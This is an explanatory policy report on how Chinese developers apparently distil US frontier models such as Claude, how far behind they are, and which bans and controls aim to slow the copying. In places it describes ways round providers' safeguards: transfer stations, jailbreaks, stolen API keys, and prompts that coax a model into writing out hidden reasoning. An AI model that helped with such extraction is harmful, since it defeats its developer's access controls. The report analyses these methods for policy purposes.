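# Policies to Slow the Copying of US Frontier AI Capabilities

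## How do followers copy a frontier AI model, and how far behind are they?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The research institute Epoch AI ranks models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. By that measure, every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States. Followers are developers that reach the same scores some months later, and most of them are now Chinese. The follower lag is the time between a capability first appearing at the frontier and a follower matching it.

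American companies and the US government want that lag to be longer, or at least more expensive to close. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic refuse customers under Chinese control, forbid customers by contract from training rival models, hide their models' reasoning and look for covert data collection. Proposed limits on releasing model weights would add another barrier. Whether these measures work depends on what followers take from frontier models and how far behind they already are.

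### What goes into a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn a stretch of text into a prediction of the next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers set these numbers in two phases. In pretraining, they run the model over trillions of words of general text and adjust the weights to improve its predictions. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal about the world and about code but is poor at following instructions or working through a long problem. Post-training improves those skills with smaller and more carefully chosen data, such as worked examples that people write and ratings that compare one answer with another. It also uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks with a checkable result and training strengthens whatever led to success.

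Many recent models write a long reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they answer. The trace is unusually good training material because it contains the method as well as the result, which is one reason companies typically hide the full version from users.

Most customers have no access to a model's weights. They send requests through an API, the interface that connects their software to a model running on its developer's machines. The developer of such a closed model can see the traffic, ban an account or withdraw the model. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall the copies.

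Helen Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, lists a model's inputs as algorithms, data and hardware. Toner heads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board. Someone who stole a leading model's weights, probably a file of several terabytes, would have the whole model and need none of those inputs. A follower with an API account gets only the model's answers, which are a kind of data, and has to supply the rest.

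### Distillation, step by step

Training a model on those answers to improve it is called distillation. The model being trained is the student, and the one that produced the answers is the teacher. The practice is common. Google distils its large Gemini models into the cheaper Flash series, and academics often distil commercial models. Distillation is unauthorised when it breaks the teacher's terms of use. US companies accuse several Chinese laboratories of this, and call it "illicit" or "adversarial" distillation.

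Google researchers introduced the original form in 2015, and it needs a close view of the teacher. At each position in a text the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token. After "the capital of Australia is" it might give Canberra 97% and Sydney 2%, and the student trains to reproduce the whole spread, so that it picks up which mistakes are nearly right. An outsider on an API usually sees only the text that came out. So the follower settles for something simpler. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, it adjusts the student to minimise

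−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the student gives to each token the teacher actually wrote, in view of everything before it. In plain terms, training makes the teacher's answer less and less surprising to the student. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls "distillation" an inaccurate name for this, but the name has stuck.

A Chinese laboratory that wants to copy Claude first needs access to its answers, but Anthropic does not sell its Claude models in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Washington think tank SCSP, describes the usual workaround, a transfer station, which is a reseller or relay that passes requests to a US model while hiding who sent them. SCSP notes that using a transfer station does not by itself prove distillation, and many customers may just want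 to use the model.

Next the follower chooses prompts, which takes most of the skill. It picks an ability it lacks, such as debugging a large codebase, and writes thousands of tasks that exercise it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, an issue brief from the American developers' industry body, lists the common targets as mathematical and scientific reasoning, coding and tool use, image interpretation, and general problem-solving. Individual prompts look like ordinary requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) includes an approximation of one, which tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and back its insights with "complete and transparent reasoning". Anthropic says it saw variations of this prompt arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts.

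The follower then collects the responses, ideally as triplets of prompt, reasoning trace and final answer. If the provider hides the trace, the follower can try prompting the teacher to write a substitute. Anthropic says DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out. The Frontier Model Forum also describes asking the teacher to criticise a draft chain of reasoning, or to grade an answer and explain the grade in full. The resulting text may differ from the teacher's hidden trace, but it can still be useful for training a student.

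The follower then filters the answers, because some will be wrong, repetitive or refusals. For a maths problem with a known solution, it can discard every response that gets a different result. For code, it can run the tests. Essays and analyses can't be checked in these ways, but a strong model can judge them. Anthropic says DeepSeek also used Claude as a judge, having it score responses against a rubric so that the scores could guide reinforcement learning.

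The last step is fine-tuning. The follower takes a base model it has already pretrained and trains it on the filtered set, adjusting the weights by the formula above. Some followers skip the imitation and instead have the frontier model write tasks, which the student practises on by reinforcement learning. Most of what the student learns this way comes from its own attempts at the tasks.

### What a follower saves, and what it still has to supply

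Copying a frontier model most obviously saves a follower the work of producing training data. Writing good worked examples by hand takes experts and money, while a frontier model produces them on demand. The amounts needed are modest by the standards of the field. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese reasoning model of January 2025, and that MiniMax, another Chinese developer, may have extracted around 100 billion tokens from Claude. Anthropic counted more than 13 million exchanges in the MiniMax campaign, which would average about 7,700 tokens each, a plausible length for long coding tasks. The token total and the exchange count are both estimates, the first by an outside group and the second by Anthropic, the aggrieved party.

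The follower also saves trial and error because it starts with thousands of examples of good answers to hard agentic tasks. The frontier developer had to run expensive experiments to learn what those answers look like.

It is harder to estimate how much computing power distillation saves. Epoch AI guesses that the savings are several-fold but calls the evidence patchy. Gains on single benchmarks can look enormous, but they may be misleading because a student model can be trained specifically for a test. Broader comparisons suggest smaller savings. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training method, so it accounts for at most a six-fold saving in that case.

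Followers still need a capable base model. DeepSeek distilled R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models at several sizes, and the larger students scored much higher than the smallest. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science where guessing gets about 25%, R1 scored 71.5%, the 32-billion-parameter student 62.1%, and the 1.5-billion-parameter student 33.8%. On the AIME mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, the larger of these two students 72.6%, and the smaller 28.9%. Both students learned from the same teacher, so the gap between them reflects their base models, and the smaller one had little capacity to learn what R1 could teach.

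Reasoning across many kinds of task also seems to need large-scale reinforcement learning, for which the follower has to build the practice environments and pay for the runs. The follower still has to run experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, according to Epoch AI. Even a laboratory that knew the recipe for a rival's model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own version, and the frontier would advance in the meantime.

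Followers also learn from frontier labs in ways other than distillation. Researchers publish their work and take know-how with them when they change jobs. Learning that a capability is possible is sometimes enough to make rivals pursue it, as happened when several labs produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Theft is another route, and in January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files, largely about the company's AI chips.

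Sources disagree about how much of the Chinese developers' progress comes from distillation. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that three US agencies, in a joint advisory, called distillation the "critical core" of those developers' strategy. Toner thinks it is unlikely to be even the main factor.

### Measuring the lag

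Any estimate of the lag depends on the choice of capability measure, leader, follower, and rule for when the follower has caught up. Published estimates differ on all of these, which is why they disagree by months.

Epoch AI's most careful estimate, published in May 2026, found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For every day from 1 January to 28 May, the analysts took the best open-weight model available and looked back for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. Because ECI scores are uncertain, they recalculated the index many times on resampled benchmark results and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead at least 5% of the time.

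That rule is generous because it counts a model as having matched an older leader even if it is probably worse. When the analysts instead required a higher score, the lag grew to six months. They also think their figure may be too low for two other reasons. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune harder for the public tests. Closed laboratories also do not always release their strongest models, so the true frontier may be ahead of the one Epoch AI can score.

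In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open-weight models on hacking tasks only and put them 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best models from February, a lag of four months. On simulated networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack alone, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November, a lag of seven months.

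DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On one of the simulated networks, where the attack takes 32 steps and AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours, it did worse than a model released seven months earlier that had not been at the cyber frontier. So 4 to 7 months slightly understates its lag. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has few such networks. It also says it made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models.

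The newest estimate of the lag in cyber skills is longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives an October 2026 estimate of 6 to 7 months, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight model. That estimate uses different tests, so it does not by itself mean that open models have fallen further behind.

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that publishes career advice and podcasts, says that China's best models score about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier, but it does not name its source for the number. Epoch AI's estimate is similar. It found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and December 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. The longest lag was in passing the original GPT-4, which Chinese developers did not do until May 2024.

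The estimates of four months and six and a half months measure different gaps. An open-against-closed comparison counts any downloadable model as a follower, wherever it comes from. In July 2023 that could be Llama 2-70B from the American company Meta, which scores 113 on the ECI, while the Chinese model Baichuan1-7B from the month before scores 90. A China-against-US comparison excludes Llama from the followers and includes Chinese models that nobody can download, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus.

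By 2026 it mattered less whether one compared open models with closed ones or Chinese models with American ones. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier is closed, so both comparisons often pick the same follower. In the spring that was Kimi K2.6, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, with 151.6 points against 149.1 for Qwen 3.6 Plus. The rest of the difference between the estimates comes from the period covered and the rule for catching up. For its China figure, Epoch AI treats two models as equal if they are within one ECI point, which is much stricter than the 5% rule. When it applied a strict rule to open models, it got a lag of six months, close to its China figure of six and a half.

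### From index points to months

The ECI also allows a rough conversion that anyone can do by hand. If the frontier rises at a steady rate, a gap in points divided by the rate is a gap in time. Epoch AI puts the rise at 14 points a year since September 2024, and a line drawn from April 2024, when progress sped up, gives about 15. SCSP's October 2026 report has Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 158. So:

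(163 − 158) ÷ 15 points a year = ⅓ of a year, or about four months.

With 14 points a year it comes to 4.3 months.

Release dates provide a check on the conversion. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. In Epoch AI's May table, the closest American scores are 157.7 for GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, and 158.2 for GPT-5.5, released on 23 April. Kimi K3 arrived about three to four and a half months after these American models with similar scores, and the conversion falls inside that range. The match is a bit lucky, since Epoch AI revises scores slightly from one edition to the next.

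There are two reasons to be cautious about the result. First, the scores are uncertain. The interval around GPT-5.5 alone runs from 155 to 166, twice as wide as the gap being converted, and only some of that error is common to all models and cancels out in a comparison. Second, the conversion is comparable to estimates under the strict rules, not to Epoch AI's headline figure. It converts the 8-point gap from May to more than six months, while the headline for the same period was four, so the match between Kimi K3's four months and that headline doesn't show that nothing changed.

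*How far behind are open models?* shows that a lag can be dated in two ways. DeepSeek-R1 reached a threshold 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview, so the lag could be assigned to September 2024, when o1-preview came out, or to January 2025, when R1 did. Counting from the leader's release shows how long its advantage lasted, which is what a policy-maker wants to know, but this can't be measured until the follower catches up. Most published figures instead count back from the follower's release.

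The gap between followers and the frontier varies by skill, and an average over benchmarks hides this variation. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that Kimi K3 took first place in a human-preference ranking of website code, with 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored about 39%, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models score close to 90%. A joint British and American government evaluation also found it well behind the leading US models at offensive hacking.

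Some measures don't estimate a time lag. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the performance gap between the US and China as "effectively closed", based largely on the Arena leaderboard, where people vote between pairs of answers. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points there and Alibaba's had 1,449. Under the usual Elo formula, that gap means voters prefer Anthropic's model about 58 times in 100. This is compatible with a lag of several months, because casual voters often cannot tell two strong chatbots apart. Their preferences are also the wrong measure of dangerous capabilities.

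### What each policy tries to deny

A follower needs access to a teacher model, permission or a willingness to proceed without it, reasoning traces, a large volume of answers, a good base model and computing power. The policies can be grouped fairly cleanly by these needs. The last row is included because the others depend on it. It includes the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive items under US export rules.

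| Policy | Input it tries to deny | What a follower may still have |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing customers in China or under majority Chinese ownership | An account with the teacher | Access through transfer stations |
| Terms of use against training rival models | The legal right to train on the answers | The answers |
| Hiding reasoning traces | The teacher's worked method | Final answers, and reasoning that prompts coax out |
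| Detecting and blocking covert collection | Answers in bulk on a chosen skill | Small or well-disguised collections |
| Limits on US open-weight releases | A free base model, and a teacher that nobody can switch off | Chinese open-weight models |
| Chip export controls and the Entity List | Computing power for pretraining, experiments and reinforcement learning | Chips already in hand, smuggled, rented abroad or made in China |

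## How much do Chinese models owe to copying US ones?

Stopping distillation can slow Chinese developers by no more than distillation was speeding them up. This limits what most of these policies can achieve, but the limit is hard to estimate because only the developers know how they trained their models. Outside estimates of the extra lag without distillation range from very little to about three to six months. American companies and agencies have published a good deal of evidence that copying happens, but much less on how much it helps.

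### The accusations

OpenAI complained first, in January 2025, days after DeepSeek's R1 shook stock markets. It said it had seen indications that DeepSeek had distilled the models behind ChatGPT, as Mint's *Why ‘distillation’ has become the scariest word for AI companies* reported. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had run over 16 million exchanges (a request and Claude's reply) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

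On 23 April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts and jailbreaks to extract capabilities from American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In June Anthropic added Alibaba to its list, and in September its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave much larger figures. Anthropic gives all its figures as minimums.

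| Disclosed | Developer | Claude exchanges | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | MiniMax | 13 million | Not stated |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | 3.4 million | Not stated |
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | 150,000 | Not stated |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | 151 million | May to July |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | 23 million | May to July |
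| September 2026 | DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| September 2026 | Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| September 2026 | Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their figures can't be added. The September rows alone come to about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times the February total. Some of that rise may come from better detection rather than more copying, but Anthropic's figures don't show how much.

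On 22 July, Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions the next day, as the Japanese technology site PC Watch reported in *好調の中国AI「Kimi K3」に米政府が待った、Fable蒸留の疑い* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled US models, but also argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to the summary in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

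### How far the counts can be trusted

Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns "with high confidence" by correlating IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and in some cases by sharing information with other companies that saw the same actors. It traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched the timing of MiniMax's traffic to that company's public product roadmap. These methods are sensible, but outsiders have to take the results on trust. Even SCSP, which wants stronger protection against distillation, calls the numbers "provider-reported allegations" that nobody has independently verified. Anthropic also has a stake in the numbers, since it cites the campaigns as a reason for the chip export controls it has long supported.

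Even an accurate count of exchanges would not measure how much training data the developers got. Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in one ten-day period, most of which were used to clean up text that Zhipu had already distilled. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed off the replies as their own models' work. It says Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of these exchanges for training, so the rest may never have been used that way.

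Long tasks also inflate the exchange counts, because a coding agent sends a new request after every step. If a typical task took 100 exchanges (an assumption for illustration), Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would be about 1.5 million tasks, which is about the size of the largest open collections of training examples. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* lists Stanford Alpaca, from 2023, at 52,000 prompts, and OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 collection of reasoning examples, at 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens. Alibaba's collection would therefore be roughly the size of OpenThoughts 3 if one counts tasks, but more than a hundred times as large if one counts exchanges.

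Nathan Lambert, who helped build Olmo 3, did a similar exercise with the February numbers in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. For Moonshot and MiniMax, he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gave 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training. By that standard, DeepSeek's later 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks are not negligible.

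The counts also leave out some copying, because they cover only what Anthropic caught on Claude. Anthropic says SenseTime, another Chinese developer, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Those conversations would never show up as SenseTime traffic.

### The joint advisory

The US government makes the strongest claim. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the government's civilian cybersecurity agency) say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development.

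They infer this from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns. But scale shows how badly the developers wanted the data, which is weak evidence of how much it helped them. And "billions of tokens" isn't obviously a lot when a single open dataset has 10 billion.

The agencies say DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Oddly, at least eight of the twelve came out after both releases, including Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5.

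The agencies may mean later updates, since DeepSeek released a new R1 in May 2025 and several successors to V3 later that year. That would account for most of the list, but the dates still wouldn't work. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025, so nobody could have distilled it by the middle of that year. The passage on DeepSeek gives no version numbers, so it's unclear whether the agencies got the period wrong or merged several campaigns into one. Either way, the list does little to explain the original R1. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are the clearest candidates for its teachers, and the list doesn't include OpenAI's o1, the reasoning model that R1 was competing with.

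The agencies' claim about Kimi K3 has a similar problem. They say Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Fable 5 to train it, which matches what Kratsios said in July. Anthropic doesn't make this claim in its own September report. It says the campaigns targeted its Opus models, and the only developer it describes targeting Fable is Zhipu, which gave up when the model's cyber safeguards got in the way. There was also little time to train on Fable's outputs, since Anthropic published Fable 5's safety documentation on 9 June, five weeks before Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Lambert concludes in *How distillation is used today* that Fable likely had no effect on Kimi K3 as a teacher. The agencies may have unpublished evidence.

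### Evidence from China

Reuters has better evidence that the practice is common. Its reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents, and published their findings in November 2026. The Straits Times carried the report as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The people who wrote these documents were describing their own work and had no reason to exaggerate it for an American audience.

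In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In April 2025, Alibaba's own researchers described a more systematic method. They had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before training smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan reported using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems.

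The review found that distillation has spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. But most of the documents concern small models for particular jobs, and ten thousand examples for one model is the scale of a research project. The review therefore doesn't establish how much of a flagship model like Kimi K3 comes from American outputs.

The outputs of some Chinese models also offer evidence of copying. They measurably resemble those of American models, and some of the models identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Lambert thinks this comes from training directly on Claude's text, in which phrases like "I'm Claude" regularly appear. But Beren (2026), a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, points out that reasoning traces from American models are now all over the internet. A developer could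 therefore train on some of them by accident.

### What the copying costs

Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have been cheap at list prices. Suppose that Claude wrote 2,000 tokens in each exchange and that Anthropic charged $25 per million output tokens:

151 million × 2,000 = 302 billion tokens

302 billion ÷ 1 million × $25 = about $7.5 million

Both inputs are assumptions, and the bill depends heavily on the first, the number of tokens per exchange. With Lambert's 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, it would be $38 million to $94 million. A coding agent also sends its instructions, the code and the conversation so far with every request. An input of 20,000 tokens at an assumed $5 per million would add $15 million, twice the original bill, before any discount for repeated text. The actual bill could well be lower than the list price, however. The agencies say that Chinese companies save money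 by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers, and Anthropic says the relays often use stolen cards and API keys.

None of these sums would stop a large laboratory. Moonshot's 23 million exchanges would cost $1.15 million under the first set of assumptions, or $2.3 million at Fable 5's price of $50 per million output tokens. Fortune (2026) reports that Moonshot raised $2 billion in May.

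Because the sums are small, the companies' willingness to pay them is also weak evidence of how much the data is worth. DeepSeek V4 costs $0.87 per million output tokens, so 302 billion tokens from it would cost roughly $260,000. A developer that pays almost thirty times as much for Claude's tokens, and evades bans to get them, must think they are better. But that only shows the data is worth a few million dollars to a company like Alibaba, and data that saves it a week could be worth that much.

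The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the data that DeepSeek acquired by distillation. Paying for that data would add little to the total. Even the 12.1 million exchanges that Anthropic counted in July 2026 would cost only about $600,000 at 2,000 tokens each. The agencies' objection is stronger if "true cost" means what DeepSeek would have had to spend to produce data of that quality by itself.

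### What a student gains in experiments

University teams showed early on that a narrow skill is cheap to copy. In early 2025, Berkeley researchers said they had recreated OpenAI's reasoning model for $450 in 19 hours, and a team from Stanford and the University of Washington said it had built a reasoning model for less than $50 in computing credits, according to CNBC's *How DeepSeek used distillation to train its artificial intelligence model*. Both teams started from capable models that others had trained, so these costs cover only the last step of training.

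The gains are largest when the student model begins with little ability. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, on reasoning written by commercial models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose from 0.76% to between 52% and 55%, depending on the teacher, compared with 3.43% after training on questions and answers alone. The starting score suggests that the model rarely answered in the expected format before training, so some of the gain probably came from learning that format. On the harder MATH problems, it reached 12% to 16%, compared with 11% from questions and answers alone.

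A model that is already good may gain nothing from training on another model's outputs. *DistillGuard* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the outputs of the larger Qwen3-14B, and the smaller model's score on 500 mathematics problems went from 68.4% to 67.8%. Its coding score fell by three points and its conversation score rose slightly. Training on answers without the reasoning cut the mathematics score to 31.4%. Qwen3-14B comes from the same family as the smaller model and wasn't far ahead of it, whereas a Chinese base model has more to learn from Claude.

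Training on a large number of examples from a stronger model can help a lot, but returns diminish, often quickly. The Hindustan Times reports that a small model DeepSeek trained on 800,000 examples from its strongest model went from 14.6% to 45.8% on a popular mathematics test. *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026) found that student models learning to summarise court opinions got most of the benefit from few documents and then levelled off. With one teacher, GPT-5-mini, performance often fell at 100 documents and recovered at 1,000. The researchers tested whether a student's limited capacity caused the plateau by letting the training adjust more of one 1.7-billion-parameter student, but the plateau remained.

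Size was the limit for another small student model. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters never caught up with its teacher, even when the researchers changed the number of traces, mixed in cleaner data or trained it for longer. A student with 4 billion parameters surpassed the teacher.

*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) studies on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own attempts and learns from the teacher's feedback on them. The students became more reliable at problems they could already solve some of the time, but the set of problems they could solve at all barely changed. If that held for large models, which it may not, distillation would be good at improving abilities a follower already has but poor at creating new ones. On-policy distillation also usually needs the teacher's probabilities,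 which an ordinary API customer doesn't get.

Most of these students have 7 billion parameters or fewer, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. A bigger student can learn more from its teacher, but it also starts out closer to the teacher's ability, and small experiments can't show which effect is larger. Anthropic could help by publishing more details of its own research. It says it found "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and agentic tasks from fewer exchanges than the Chinese developers collected, but it doesn't give the size of the uplift or the number of exchanges.

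### How much slower would they be without it?

The size of the gap between US and Chinese models over time doesn't show how much the Chinese ones owe to copying, and SCSP cautions that "convergence does not establish causation". By SCSP's reading of Epoch AI's chart, American models led by roughly 26 ECI points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. Kimi K3 then came within 5 points of Fable 5. Most of the narrowing therefore came before or around late 2024, the earliest date that the agencies give for the campaigns, although the gap shrank again in the months when Anthropic counted the most traffic. Earlier copying could have gone unnoticed, and Chinese engineers were improving anyway.

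People who train models tend to give low estimates of copying's contribution. Beren calls it "oversold". He argues that developers use distilled data mainly to get started, and that the big gains come later, in reinforcement learning, where text from another model doesn't help and can even hurt. Developers can also get started without distilled data. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, directly from a pretrained base model, and it worked, though less efficiently. A developer can also have its own model try each problem many times and train on the correct solutions, or pay Chinese experts to write examples, as American companies pay experts in the West. Beren says laboratories distil because it is much cheaper, and that Zyphra does it too.

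Lambert's view is similar, but he allows for a larger effect. He thinks distillation helps most when a model enters a new field, such as the research-level physics in the CritPt benchmark, where American models are far ahead. A follower can collect about a million prompts and good answers, train on them, and then start the long work of filtering, further data generation and reinforcement learning. He expects distillation's share of the final result to keep shrinking as reinforcement learning grows. In his experience, a smaller model is sometimes a better teacher than the strongest one.

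Both arguments leave out another use of Claude. Beren says that the hard part of reinforcement learning is building varied practice environments that a model can't cheat. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories gave this work to Claude. It says Alibaba used Claude to help develop reinforcement-learning environments, Zhipu had it write tasks, solutions and tests, and Xiaomi had it reconstruct developers' working environments from transcripts. The laboratories may therefore gain more from Claude's engineering work than from training on its text. A ban on Chinese customers would stop this use if the laboratories couldn't evade it, but detecting distillation would do little to prevent it.

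The case that copying contributes a lot rests on computing power. American companies now use more than half of theirs for reinforcement learning and related methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to the Hindustan Times. Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, gives a follower some of the benefit without the chips. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that without it the Chinese lag, which the newspaper puts at three to six months, could almost double. That implies distillation saves Chinese companies at most about three to six months, though the article doesn't explain how he reached his estimate. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu together, and Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes up for only part of a ten-fold gap.

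Insiders also disagree, and each side has an obvious interest in the answer it gives. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, offers the closest thing to a test of how much copying helps. In July its founder, Zhang Yiming, forbade its AI division to distil other companies' models. He told staff that copying Claude would at best let ByteDance keep closing the gap and would make it hard to overtake, according to the Chinese outlet LatePost, cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. The Information reported instead that he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House. Zhang acknowledged that the ban was causing ByteDance to fall behind,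 and he had little reason to exaggerate that to his own staff. He didn't say how many months it had lost, and ByteDance has more money and chips than most Chinese developers, so the effect on others may differ.

Interconnected, a blog on technology and China, argues that losing the ability to distill US models would set Chinese developers back only temporarily, because a domestic industry would spring up to supply the data. It expects independent laboratories to suffer most, since companies like ByteDance and Xiaomi have large stores of data from their own users.

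## Which customers do US AI companies refuse, and do the bans hold?

A lab needs an account with a US AI company before it can collect answers from that company's model, so the most direct policy is to refuse the lab an account. OpenAI and Google mostly decide by a customer's location, while Anthropic also considers who owns the customer. Chinese labs have evaded Anthropic's stricter rule on a very large scale, although buying Claude through a relay service is worse than having a contract with Anthropic.

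### Country blocks

OpenAI publishes a list of the countries it serves, and China isn't on it. It keeps no separate list of barred countries, so any place not on the published list is unsupported. OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* says the company may suspend anyone "accessing or offering access" from elsewhere, which covers resellers as well as users. Because the rule depends on where the user is, customers from supported countries may have trouble logging in when they travel, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*.

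OpenAI used to enforce its restrictions on Chinese users loosely. China's government had long blocked ChatGPT, but Chinese developers could still build tools on OpenAI's models through its API. OpenAI blocked that access in July 2024. GZERO Media noted at the time that the company gave no specific reason and that no government had forced it to act.

A company can get around a country block by opening an office in a country where the service is allowed. Chinese companies often choose Singapore.

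### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic's terms already barred the use of Claude in certain regions, including China, but Chinese companies kept buying it through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (4 September 2025) extended the ban to any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of a country where Anthropic doesn't sell, wherever that organisation operates. This includes entities "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions".

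The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* describes Anthropic as the first major US AI company to impose such a ban. The article names the four countries that matter most, but Anthropic's wording applies to every unsupported region. The ban also covers customers who use Claude through a cloud provider. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude on their clouds, so a ban on direct customers alone would have left three large gaps.

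Anthropic gave several reasons. Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and Anthropic argues that companies would find such demands hard to resist wherever they operate and whatever their staff prefer. Subsidiaries could also use Claude to build applications that end up serving a hostile military, to improve their parents' models through distillation, or to compete globally with companies from the US and allied countries.

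The legal argument is the best justification for an ownership test. The managers of a Singapore subsidiary may be honest, but Beijing can pressure the parent company to give them orders. Preventing distillation is a weaker justification because most Chinese-owned companies aren't training large models, so the rule turns away many customers to block a few laboratories. The last reason is plainly commercial as well as patriotic, but Anthropic expected the rule to lose it some business, so it is hard to dismiss the whole policy as self-serving.

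### Three customers

For example, the old country block allowed a Singapore subsidiary wholly owned by a Chinese company, because Singapore is a supported country. The new rule bars the subsidiary because its owner is Chinese, even if all its staff and servers are in Singapore.

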